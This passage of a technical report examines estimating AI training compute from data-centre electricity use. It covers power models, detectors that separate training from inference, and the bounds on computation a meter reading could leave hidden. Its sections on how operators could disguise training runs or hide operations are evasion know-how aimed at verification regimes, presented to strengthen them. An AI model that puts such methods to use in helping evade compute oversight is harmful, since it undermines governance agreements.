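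*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* estimates power for a whole server of eight H100s. It combines the Brookhaven measurements with published readings from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a computing provider, for training runs on up to 64 servers. Each server drew an average of 7.67 kilowatts when 64 of them trained a 175-billion-parameter model, close to the 7.79 kilowatts for a single server training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. If the eight GPUs in that single server had each drawn their full 700 watts, they would have accounted for about 72% of its power.

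The researchers fitted a formula to these data. For language models it is:

server power in kilowatts = 1.86 + 6.89 × log(x) ÷ (5.11 + log(x))

Here 1.86 is the server's idle power, and x is the number of operations each server performs in one training step. The formula's energy estimates were off by about 11% on average for the workloads used to fit it and about 5% for four others. Multiplying each run's duration by the server's rated power gave an average error of 37%, and using the GPUs' rated power alone gave 27%.

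The formula can predict electricity use from a known training job, but it can't reliably estimate compute from electricity use. With base-10 logarithms, raising x from 10^17 to 10^18 increases the predicted power by only 1%, much less than the formula's own error. Also, x measures the size of a step, not how many operations the server performs per second.

### Idle and failed chips

Vercellino and colleagues found that an idle H100 drew 72.5 watts, about a tenth of its rated power. The four GPUs and two processors in their server together idled at about 420 watts, or 12% of their combined rating. Those readings came from software and left out memory, fans and network cards. Researchers metered the whole server at Brookhaven, which idled at 1.86 kilowatts, or 18% of its rating. Its eight GPUs and two processors would account for only about 0.7 kilowatts of that if they idled at the power Vercellino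 and colleagues measured.

Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a data centre with about 2,840 of their servers and 10 megawatts of computing equipment to see how idle servers affect a site's electricity use. They based the jobs on power profiles from real training and fine-tuning runs, and left out cooling. The last two columns are calculated from their results and their idle figure of 420 watts.

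| Servers occupied, on average | Average power | Average power per occupied server | Share of electricity used by idle servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.38 MW | 4.2 kW | 40% |
| 40% | 3.56 MW | 3.1 kW | 20% |
| 60% | 4.74 MW | 2.8 kW | 10% |
| 80% | 5.91 MW | 2.6 kW | 4% |

Four times as much work required only two and a half times as much power. A verifier who measured the ratio of work to power at the busiest site and applied it to the quietest would overestimate the quietest site's work by about 60%. The simulated site never drew more than about 7.3 megawatts, even when jobs occupied every server, so its 10-megawatt rating would also be a poor basis for an estimate.

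A verifier could measure idle load by reading the meter while the operator pauses all work for a few minutes. On-board power readings or scheduling records would then show how many chips were idle during the period in question. The idle share can change substantially as an operator improves its software. Over the year to May 2025, better use of Google's machines cut the energy per Gemini prompt by a factor of 1.4, apart from any improvement in the models.

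Chip failures add a little more overhead. When one GPU breaks, the other seven in its server may have to stop working on the job too, and a crash can leave thousands of healthy chips idle until the job restarts. Meta spent more than 90% of its Llama 3.1 run on effective training. If servers idled at 1.86 kilowatts for 10% of the time and drew 7.9 kilowatts the rest of the time, the interruptions used about 2.5% of the energy.

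The verifier shouldn't subtract that loss if the conversion factor already includes it, as Llama's does. In that case, the verifier should subtract only the electricity used by chips that weren't assigned to the job.

### On-site generation and batteries

For a site that also generates or stores electricity, the full balance is:

site consumption = electricity from the grid + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging − electricity sent back to the grid

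If a 100-megawatt site gets 30 megawatts from its own gas turbines, a verifier who relies on the grid meter will miss 30% of its consumption. On-site generation supplied only 0.02 of the 43.6 terawatt-hours Google consumed in 2025, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. That share may grow. PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions* reports that one of the sites Google is building in Texas pairs a data centre with more than a gigawatt of wind, solar and battery capacity.

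Batteries mainly change when a site draws electricity. Storage inside racks covers fluctuations lasting milliseconds to seconds, while larger batteries for the whole facility can cover minutes, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Even a battery that could run a 100-megawatt site for an hour would hold less than 0.05% of the electricity the site uses in 90 days. Charging and emptying it every day, with 10% of the energy lost each time, would add about 0.4% to the site's consumption. Batteries have little effect on a long-term total, but they can hide the short-term pattern that a verifier might use to recognise training.

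### Power smoothing

Some operators deliberately make chips use electricity when they have no useful work to do, because large training runs can destabilise the power grid.

In most large runs, all the GPUs compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that a GPU can draw nearly its maximum power while computing and close to its idle power while communicating. They say the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts across all the GPUs in a run. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* estimates that the power draw of an 80,000-chip cluster could swing by about 24 megawatts within 20 milliseconds.

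Generators can't follow changes this fast. NVIDIA says they can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand. Repeated swings in demand are also dangerous because they can build up an oscillation if they match a natural frequency of the grid. In the training run that Choukse and colleagues analysed, most of the fluctuation fell between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines can oscillate at less than 1 cycle per second, and neighbouring power plants at 1 to 2.5. The shafts of large turbines have natural frequencies of about 7 cycles per second and above, and prolonged vibration at one of these could crack them.

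In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida sent power swings of about 200 megawatts into the grid, causing oscillations that stopped only when operators disconnected the unit. Choukse and colleagues warn that large training runs could cause larger swings. Utilities may therefore limit how fast a data centre's power can change and how much it can vary within a second.

Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to comply:

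- **Filler work in software.** Their program, Firefly, runs extra matrix multiplications whenever a GPU's activity falls. It could keep a GPU at its full rated power and slowed the training by less than 5%.
- **A power floor in the GPU.** The GB200 can keep its power above a chosen level, limit how fast the power rises or falls, and hold it up for a set time after work stops. In a simulation based on a real training run, a floor at 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%.
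- **Storage in the rack.** Batteries or capacitors charge while the GPUs communicate and discharge while they compute. This avoids deliberately wasting energy but requires more equipment.

The GB200's built-in power floor doesn't always smooth power enough. The floor can be set no higher than 90% of rated power, while short peaks can reach at least 110%, so each GPU's power may still vary by 20% of its rating. A 100-megawatt training run couldn't keep its power swings within a 10-megawatt limit using the floor alone. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining GPU smoothing with energy storage in the racks.

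Companies disagree about how long the GPU feature will last. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with the GPU's usual five years. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the life of such built-in features at one to two years, depending on use, and describes filling the gaps with software instead. Meta also chose software, using a program that runs all the time, does less when it detects real work and slows training by less than 3%. The program can make a GB200 draw nearly 800 watts, more than 80% of the 960-watt limit in Meta's original plan.

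Filler work weakens the link between electricity and useful computation because the extra multiplications are real hardware operations that contribute nothing to the model. If the conversion factor comes from a run without smoothing, 10.5% more energy will make the estimate of model FLOP 10.5% too high. Choukse and colleagues also considered running a useful lower-priority job as filler, but saving and restoring its progress would cause delays. Rack storage flattens power use over time but barely changes total energy use.

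Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that power smoothing is found mainly at training sites, since inference doesn't cause similar fluctuations.

### Estimating computation at a 100-megawatt site

Suppose a site draws an average of 100 megawatts for 90 days and has no generation or storage of its own. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Over 90 days, 100 megawatts comes to 7.8 × 10^14 joules.
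2. Dividing by a PUE of 1.2 leaves 6.5 × 10^14 joules for the computing equipment.
3. If 65% of that reaches the AI chips, they use 4.2 × 10^14 joules.
4. At Llama's 4.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, the total is about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Plausible range | Total (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
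| Meter error | none | 0.5% either way | 2.05 to 2.07 |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.09 to 1.3 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| Share of equipment power reaching the chips | 65% | 50% to 70% | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Share of chip energy spent on idling or filler | none | 0 to 20% | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| Conversion factor, H100-class chips | 4.9 × 10^11 | 3.2 to 6.1 × 10^11 | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| Conversion factor, chip model unknown | 4.9 × 10^11 | 2.7 to 9.8 × 10^11 | 1.1 to 4.1 |

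The conversion factor has the largest effect even when the verifier knows the site uses H100s. The lower end of its range comes from Llama 4 Scout, and the upper end assumes the chips in the Llama 3.1 run drew 80% of their rated power. If the verifier doesn't know the chip model, the range runs from A100s to GB200s and is far wider than any other in the table.

For a site known to use H100s, the estimate ranges from 0.8 to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP if every input takes the plausible value that most lowers or most raises it. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way. Treating them as independent and combining the ranges on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.0 to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, with the conversion factor accounting for about two-thirds of the combined variance. This range may be too narrow if the errors are correlated, for instance because a careless operator has both inefficient cooling and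 poorly used chips.

The lower end of that interval is almost exactly at the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, so the verifier couldn't be very confident that the site had exceeded it, even if all the computation had gone into training one model.

Better metering would narrow the estimate. Meters on the racks would make the PUE unnecessary, and on-board readings could show how much of each rack's power reached the chips and how many chips were idle. If the verifier learned that all three inputs matched their starting values, the estimate would still range from 1.3 to 2.6 × 10^26, solely because of uncertainty in the conversion factor. Only a test run of the operator's training job would narrow that range further.

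## Telling training from inference and other uses

The estimate of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP for a 100-megawatt site covers all the computation its chips did in 90 days. That might include training several models, running models for users, failed experiments and weather simulations. A rule about training applies to only part of that total, so a verifier also needs to know what the chips were used for.

### Why total energy can't settle the question

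The 10-megawatt site performed 10^25 operations in 23 days, enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes a third as many operations per token as training, so the site could instead have processed 50 trillion tokens with a finished model of the same size. The real inference figure would be lower because generating text uses more energy per operation, but the main meter would show the same total electricity use in both cases.

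Training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same number. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes this as a physical constraint that an operator can't escape. But the difference helps a verifier only if they know how many tokens the site processed, and an operator hiding training could misstate that number too.

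Average power is a slightly better clue. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) reports that GPUs run at maximum power while a language model processes a user's prompt, but often at less than half of that while it generates the reply. A site that averages half its rated power might therefore be serving users, or it might be training a model on half its chips.

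### How developers divide their compute

AI developers' spending suggests that they use many of their chips for work other than training, and that a verifier who counted all their electricity as training would greatly overestimate training compute.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which develops Claude, spent about $4.1 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, a split of roughly 60% to 40%. The R&D figure comes from a press report of what the company spent on training models. Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%. This calculation assumes that the entire cost of serving customers is compute.

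R&D compute includes much more than the final training runs of released models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. If R&D takes 60% of a developer's compute, final runs would account for 6% to 14% of the total. A verifier who attributed all the developer's electricity use to final runs would overestimate their compute by a factor of 7 to 17. These figures are rough because the calculation combines data from different companies and years, and assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of computation for every purpose.

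The figures for 2026 are larger but less informative. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute cost at $5.6 billion in the second quarter, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third. The research firm Sacra points out that the third-quarter expense includes more than serving customers, so comparing it with revenue doesn't reveal the inference share.

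Even with a precise company-wide split between training and inference, a verifier wouldn't know much about one building. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns workloads to chips across several cloud providers. A site could serve users one week and train a model the next.

### The iteration cadence

The timing of a site's power use is more useful than the total for telling training from other uses. During synchronous training, the GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging results, which causes power swings that strain the grid and follow a regular rhythm called the iteration cadence.

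*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, using figures that Ko and Zhu (2025) drew from published measurements. Computing takes 55% to 80% of each iteration, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. If a run draws 50 megawatts while computing, its power draw would therefore fall to about 35 megawatts and recover roughly once a second. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026) describes how instruments on the power grid can also detect such oscillations.

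The cadence stands out at a large site because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. If 10,000 GPUs each swing by 200 watts in step, the total swings by 2 megawatts. If they fluctuate independently, the swings mostly cancel, and the typical total swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips, to about 20 kilowatts. The cadence is hard to detect on a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues found that it changed the power draw of one A100, with no other GPUs to exchange results with, by only about 0.4%.

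The iteration rate also varies. Every iteration waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. A detector that looks for a single exact frequency can therefore lose the signal.

Some training runs take much longer than a second per step. In the 64,000-GPU job that Golden and colleagues recorded, the median step took 19.3 seconds, or about 0.05 cycles per second. A detector built for cycles of about a second could miss the main power cycle in such a job, though power may also vary within each step.

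### Why inference has no steady cadence

During inference, separate copies of a model can answer different users without waiting for each other. Scher and Thiergart identify this as the main difference from training, where chips have to stay closely linked to combine results from different batches of data.

Each copy's power use is also irregular. Serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step of text generation, so the amount of work keeps changing. Prompts arrive at unpredictable times and cause short bursts of higher power. Inference power can fluctuate as much as training power or more, but Kimpson and colleagues expect the fluctuations to be spread over many frequencies, without a strong peak at any one.

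This is only a tendency, because some inference is regular too. A company might run a model on millions of stored documents overnight, or dedicate a group of servers to processing prompts under constant load. Either could produce a repeating cycle. Ontiveros and colleagues also note that serving large reasoning models can require many servers to work together, which makes the servers' power use look more like that of training.

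### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to tell from inference. The model generates many answers, another program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is physically inference, but the update that follows has a forward pass, a backward pass and an exchange of results, like other training.

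If the model generates answers for 100 seconds and the chips then spend 20 seconds on updates, the training cadence would be present only a sixth of the time. If the developer used separate groups of chips for the two jobs, one rack's meter might show continuous inference and another's continuous training, even though both groups were improving the same model.

California counts reinforcement learning toward a model's training compute, so a verifier who labelled all text generation as inference would probably leave out much of the relevant computation. The detectors below are little help here, since none of the researchers lists reinforcement learning of a language model among the workloads they tested.

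### Detecting training with the chip's own sensors

Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and the traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server. Their data cover 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. About 60% of the runs were training, a quarter were inference, and the rest included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips.

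A random forest, a program that builds hundreds of decision trees from labelled examples and combines their votes, was used to detect training from statistics on 30-second windows. It classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

The method was at least 99.4% accurate when tested on a GPU model that was missing from the examples it had learned from. However, a program that had learned from a single consumer card often did worse than chance on data-centre chips, so a verifier would need examples from a range of hardware.

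With a 3% false-alarm rate, about 300 of 10,000 chips doing only inference would appear to be training at any moment. A verifier could look for a group of chips that repeatedly sets off alarms, but an unusual inference job might also cause repeated false alarms on thousands of chips.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training, using 20 families of disguise, and improving the detector in response. The final version averaged 95.2% against disguises that were not among its examples, or 92.2% when the tests included disguises designed with knowledge of how an earlier version worked internally. Against the hardest of these, detection fell to between 43% and 87%. Every disguise tried on training across several GPUs failed at least 99.6% of the time, which is encouraging because large models need many GPUs.

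These results depend on honest readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say that the chips would need tamper-resistant sensors, signed data and protected monitoring software.

### Detecting training with a probe on the power cable

An external probe does not rely on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the cables that supply a single H200, the successor to the H100. When the current changes, so does the magnetic field around the cables, which produces a voltage in the coil. They sampled this voltage 10 million times a second and made 930 recordings of five seconds each. The recordings cover 17 open language models, each during training and inference, and 25 other workloads.

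The detector first decides whether a recording shows AI work and then whether that work is training. It was 97% accurate on models it hadn't been trained on. The most useful clue was the optimiser update, which changes the model's parameters at the end of a training step and doesn't occur in inference. The update mostly moves data to and from memory, so the chip draws less power and leaves a distinctive pattern.

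Most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and cutting the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 39,000 readings per second, made little difference.

The probe doesn't respond to changes slower than 34 cycles per second, so it can't measure average power or total energy, and a verifier would need another meter to account for compute. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update. With a 19.3-second step, only about a quarter of randomly timed five-second recordings would catch the start of an update, so a verifier would have to record for longer.

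Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways to disguise training, which reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. They tested a detector on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. For the most effective one, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and adding a check for the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. All the recordings came from one H200, so the results may not carry over to other chips or to servers where many GPUs share a power supply.

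### Checking for declared work instead

Both detectors learn what training looks like. A verifier could instead record the work an operator has declared and raise an alarm when the chip does anything else. Baker and colleagues' pattern-matching form of compute accounting uses a similar idea, and an operator would have to imitate one particular job to defeat it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings from the same kind of coil. The detector learned only from inference and idle periods. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, usually within three seconds of the first training step, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

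If 10,000 separately monitored chips each produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, there would be more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The test also used a small model, with 168 million parameters, and a much narrower variety of requests than a commercial service handles.

The original recording has to be complete and genuine. When Kimpson left idle periods out of it, the monitor spent 99.97% of later idle time in alarm, which an inspector would notice at once. A corrupted recording can be worse, because the monitor may miss training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors can check for this by running a known training job, though this won't reveal every kind of corruption. It would be better to supervise the recording closely from the start.

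### Detecting the cadence at a site's meter

Putting a coil on every GPU would be expensive and intrusive. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether one much slower meter outside the operator's control could detect a large training run, using a simulated site because they had no measurements from a real one. A single large job received 90% of the site's AI power, with four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background. The large job was training in half of the simulations and inference in the other half.

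Their detector follows the cadence as it wanders, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the power fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. Divide each by the frame's median and take the natural logarithm. This number is the contrast.
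3. Choose one frequency in each frame so that together they form a path with high contrast and few changes of frequency.
4. Raise an alarm if the path's score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of the inference simulations exceeded.

The score is:

score = (sum of contrasts − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

A frequency ten times as strong as the median has a contrast of about 2.3. Moving to it from the neighbouring frequency incurs a penalty of 1, so the path will follow a strong cadence as it drifts, but jumping to random peaks would add little to its score. There are about 10^49 possible paths, and the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without checking them all.

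The detector caught every simulated training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% when it drifted by 1.5. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the cadence was constant but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4.

A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that never trained anything. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows. For each window, they calculated p, which is roughly the share of inference simulations that scored at least as high as that window. They then gave the window a weight of 1 ÷ (2√p), multiplied the weights, and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A window with a p of 0.01 has a weight of 5, so five in a row are enough to raise an alarm, while an ordinary window with a p of 0.5 has a weight of 0.7 and reduces the product. In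 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method produced three false alarms.

They also tested eight strategies for hiding a run. Most failed or made training much less efficient. The strongest escaped detection for a day in 13% of runs, but it needed about 93% more compute to train the model equally well. At the 10-megawatt site, a 23-day run would take about 44 days and nearly twice the electricity, which would make it harder to hide from a meter that measures only total electricity use. But watching for longer would have caught almost none of the runs that escaped detection on the first day. The 93% figure comes from a model with only 30 million parameters, and a leading model might need more or less extra compute.

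### The minimum meter

Kimpson and colleagues repeated the simulation with poorer meters to find out how fast a meter has to be.

| Readings per second | Each reading averages over | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | an instant | 100% |
| 2 | an instant | nearly 100% |
| 1 | an instant | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

The meter therefore needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second fails because it combines the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, which cancels the signal however often the meter reports. For a cadence of f cycles per second and an averaging time of τ seconds, the fraction of the swing that survives is:

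surviving fraction = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

At one cycle per second, this is 90% for a quarter of a second, 64% for half a second and zero for a full second.

Two readings a second is also the bare minimum. Many meters filter out fluctuations that are too fast for their sampling rate, and one with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies. The equipment between the chips and the meter must also let the cadence through. In the simulations, a power supply path that blocked most of the fluctuation near one cycle per second roughly halved detection.

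Many existing records don't meet this modest requirement. Utility readings are far too infrequent, and both Meta's rack logs and the H100's default power reading average over a second. The metering chips in Meta's racks are faster, so they might be good enough if someone kept their original readings. Rahman and Tajdari could use one reading a second because they also had data on memory, temperature and clock speed, and didn't rely on following the cadence.

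### False matches and missed training

These results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, but the strongest measurements come from single chips or small groups of chips, and the only site-level test is a simulation. The simulation's training model draws on published measurements, but its inference model is Kimpson and colleagues' own, and they haven't compared it with readings from a real service. If real inference is more regular than they assume, their detector's threshold would produce more false alarms. A verifier would need to reset the threshold for each site, using periods known to be free of training.

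Many loads other than training also repeat about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that involved no training, including a non-AI program running in a loop, inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a GPU's automatic power control. Three more elaborate detectors each classified all five as training at least 97% of the time. On a real A100, the power control alone produced a cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times per second. Gravitational-wave observatories keep lists of the frequencies their own equipment generates, and a verifier could make a similar list for each site. Even with such a list, an alarm would be a reason to inspect the site but would not prove a violation.

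Detectors can also miss training that lacks a steady cadence. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a loosely synchronised run, the same three detectors caught between 47% and 100% of it. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, in which distant groups of chips exchange results less often, could make detection by synchrony ineffective. Power smoothing can also flatten the cadence even when the operator isn't hiding anything, so the meter should sit between the chips and any batteries. This placement won't help if the chips themselves do extra work to fill the dips in power use.

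Finally, a site may have permission to do some training. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow small runs, and a company might fine-tune its models every day. These runs have cadences too, but a verifier can't tell from the frequency how large a run is. The verifier still has to estimate the number of operations from the energy reading.

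## Working out how much computation a meter reading could leave hidden

The estimates so far mostly assume an honest operator. A dishonest operator can choose to run the chips in ways that make the estimate wrong, so the verifier also needs to know the most computation a reading could have missed.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue that anyone who can measure the energy reaching a data centre with reasonable accuracy should be able to make a reasonable estimate of the operations performed there. They also say the heat from AI chips is difficult to mask. But they concede that such coarse measurements might reveal only large violations, and that the method for converting energy into operations needs more research.

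An operator could hide computation by keeping some energy out of the reading, wasting energy so that the declared work seems to need more than it does, or getting more operations out of each joule. Physical checks work fairly well against unmetered energy, but they do little about wasted energy and nothing about extra operations per joule.

### Missing energy

Hiding energy use means bringing in power that bypasses the meter or making the meter read low. Power can also bypass the utility's meter without any intent to deceive. ARI, an American advocacy group, reports in its article *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* that xAI ran 20 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Tennessee before the site had its full grid connection. Koopmanschap and Barten also list the utility's cooperation as a requirement for power monitoring, and a government under inspection could withhold it.

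At a declared site, the verifier can install its own meters. Baker and colleagues suggest putting one on the power unit that feeds each server, in packaging that would reveal tampering, and watching it with cameras. The readings should come at random times, or so often that the operator can't slow the chips down just before each one. Inspectors could also check the building for hidden rooms while it is under construction, as nuclear inspectors do.

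An energy balance then compares the site's main feed with the sum of the meters below it. If a hidden cable branches off between them, the main feed will read higher than the sum. A cable or generator that bypasses the main feed creates no such gap, but the heat still has to leave the building. Carrying away 10 megawatts takes about 240 litres of water per second if the water warms by 10°C. If the verifier can measure the heat to within 2%, the check would miss at most 200 kilowatts, enough for about 200 H100s.

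Scher and Thiergart also propose a check they call power accounting. The verifier uses the number and type of a site's declared chips to estimate how much power it should draw, then compares that with the actual draw to look for undeclared chips. The eight-GPU server at Brookhaven was rated at 10.2 kilowatts but never drew more than about 8.4. If a verifier expected 100 of these servers to draw their full rating, another 21 could run at full load without pushing the site above the expected draw.

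With all these checks in place, the energy in doubt at a declared site is probably no more than a few per cent.

### Wasted energy

Wasted energy passes all those checks, because the chips do draw the power and give off the heat. Baker and colleagues warn that code padded with unnecessary instructions could undermine compute accounting. If a declared job seems to need 20% more energy than it does, the verifier will accept a reading that is 20% too high, whatever the extra energy was used for.

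Wasting energy doesn't by itself hide computation. A joule used for useless work can't also be used for hidden work, and the meter reading still limits their total. The danger is that the verifier comes to accept the higher reading as normal. The verifier can't simply forbid waste, because some honest operators run filler work to protect the grid.

A better meter won't solve this, so the verifier has to examine the work. Baker and colleagues suggest having a compiler or an AI model search the declared code for calculations whose results the program never uses, although they expect this to be difficult. The pattern of power draw can help too. Kimpson tested a monitor for undeclared work, and it also detected a padded training run. That monitor and the cadence detector simulated by Kimpson and colleagues give evidence about what kind of work ran, but not how much.

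### More operations for the same joules

Even if the meters are accurate, the heat matches and the operator wastes nothing, the number of operations is still uncertain. The energy each operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed, all of which the operator chooses. On the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested, 100 joules could power 46 trillion or 91 trillion FP16 operations, depending mainly on the data. A more accurate meter would still read 100 joules in both cases.

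Baker and colleagues say the verifier is left with a "menu of options" for what a chip might have done. The operator could account for the energy by producing the results of any of them, including one with far fewer operations than the chip performed.

Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much computation a dishonest operator could hide this way. Their ambiguity bound, β, is the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with a reading, divided by the most computation the machine could have done in the declared number format over the same period. If β is 0.1, hidden work equal to a tenth of the machine's capacity could have run without making the reading suspicious.

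The calculation assumes, in the verifier's favour, that the meter is perfect and that some other method has confirmed that the declared work ran in the declared format. The second assumption is a big one, because confirming this is a separate verification problem that a power meter can't solve.

### The energy budget

The energy that a chip uses over a period has three parts:

E = r × D + c × H + O

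- D is the number of declared operations, and r is the average energy each one takes.
- H is the number of hidden operations, and c is the average energy each one takes.
- O is overhead, the energy the chip uses apart from either kind of work.

The verifier knows E and D, but knows only a range for each of r and O. Hidden work adds energy, so only a high reading is suspicious. An honest operator with demanding data and high overhead could produce a reading as high as r_high × D + O_high, so the verifier has to accept any reading up to that level or risk accusing honest operators.

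Setting E equal to this limit and solving for H gives the amount of hidden work that would just escape suspicion:

H = [(r_high − r) × D + (O_high − O)] ÷ c

This is largest when the declared work, the overhead and the hidden operations all use as little energy as possible. Kimpson and colleagues put each of them at its lowest value:

H_max = [(r_high − r_low) × D + (O_high − O_low)] ÷ c_low

To turn this into a fraction of capacity, they divide by the number of operations the chip could perform at its peak speed F. If u is the share of that capacity taken up by declared work (the declared utilisation), and ΔP is the uncertainty in overhead power, then:

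β_energy = u × (r_high − r_low) ÷ c_low + ΔP ÷ (c_low × F)

| Input | Value on the A100 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | Lowest and highest results for FP16 |
| Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 pJ | Extra energy for each additional INT8 operation on zeros |
| Overhead uncertainty | 41.2 W | Idle power from 62.9 W (cold) to 96.2 W (just after heavy work), widened by 5% each way for sensor error |
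| Peak speed | 312 × 10^12 operations per second | NVIDIA's figure for FP16 |

Each hidden operation uses so little energy partly because it runs in INT8 and partly because the chip is already switched on. Kimpson and colleagues counted only the energy that each extra operation added. Dividing the total energy by the total number of operations would have given about 0.26 pJ more per operation, because it would have included a share of the power that the chip was drawing anyway.

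With these figures, the first term is (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or 2.14, for each unit of utilisation. The overhead term is 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312), or 0.26, since the pico and the tera cancel. So:

β_energy = 2.14u + 0.26

The more declared work there is, the more hidden work the energy reading could conceal, because the verifier's uncertainty applies to every declared operation.

### The capacity limit

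Hidden operations also have to fit on the chip. Even at peak speed, the declared work takes up a share u of the time, leaving 1 − u. The hidden work can use a faster format, and an A100's peak speed is 624 trillion operations per second in INT8, twice its speed in FP16. If γ is the ratio between the two speeds, then:

β_capacity = (1 − u) × γ

The limit on hidden computation falls as declared work increases. It would be zero for a chip that spent the whole period on declared work at peak speed.

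### Combining the two limits

The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is whichever is smaller.

| Declared utilisation | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The operator chooses the utilisation, so the verifier has to plan for the worst case, which is where the two limits meet. Writing s for the 2.14 and b for the 0.26, that happens at:

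u = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ), where β = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

With the A100's figures, this gives a utilisation of 42% and a β of 1.16.

A β above one sounds impossible, since it seems to mean that a machine could hide more work than it is capable of doing. The explanation is that β measures capacity in the declared format, while the hidden work may use a faster one. Consider one second on one A100:

1. At 42% utilisation, the chip performs 131 trillion declared FP16 operations.
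2. The verifier can't tell whether each took 1.10 or 2.19 pJ, which leaves 143 joules in doubt. Overhead adds another 41 joules.
3. At 0.51 pJ each, those 184 joules could pay for about 361 trillion hidden INT8 operations.
4. The declared work leaves 58% of the second free. At 624 trillion operations per second, that is also enough time for about 361 trillion.

The chip could have performed at most 312 trillion FP16 operations in one second, so the bound is 361 ÷ 312, or 1.16. If the hidden work also had to use FP16, the bound would be 0.66.

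An ordinary, competently run training job could hide nearly as much computation as the worst case. Llama 3.1 achieved about 35% of its chips' peak speed, and at 35% utilisation the A100 formula gives a β of about 1.0. The capacity limit overstates how much could be hidden here, because it treats all the unused capacity as free time, while in a real run the chips spend much of that time waiting for data or for each other. Published peak speeds also inflate the estimate. Using the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues achieved, which were only 25% higher in INT8 than in FP16, lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.91.

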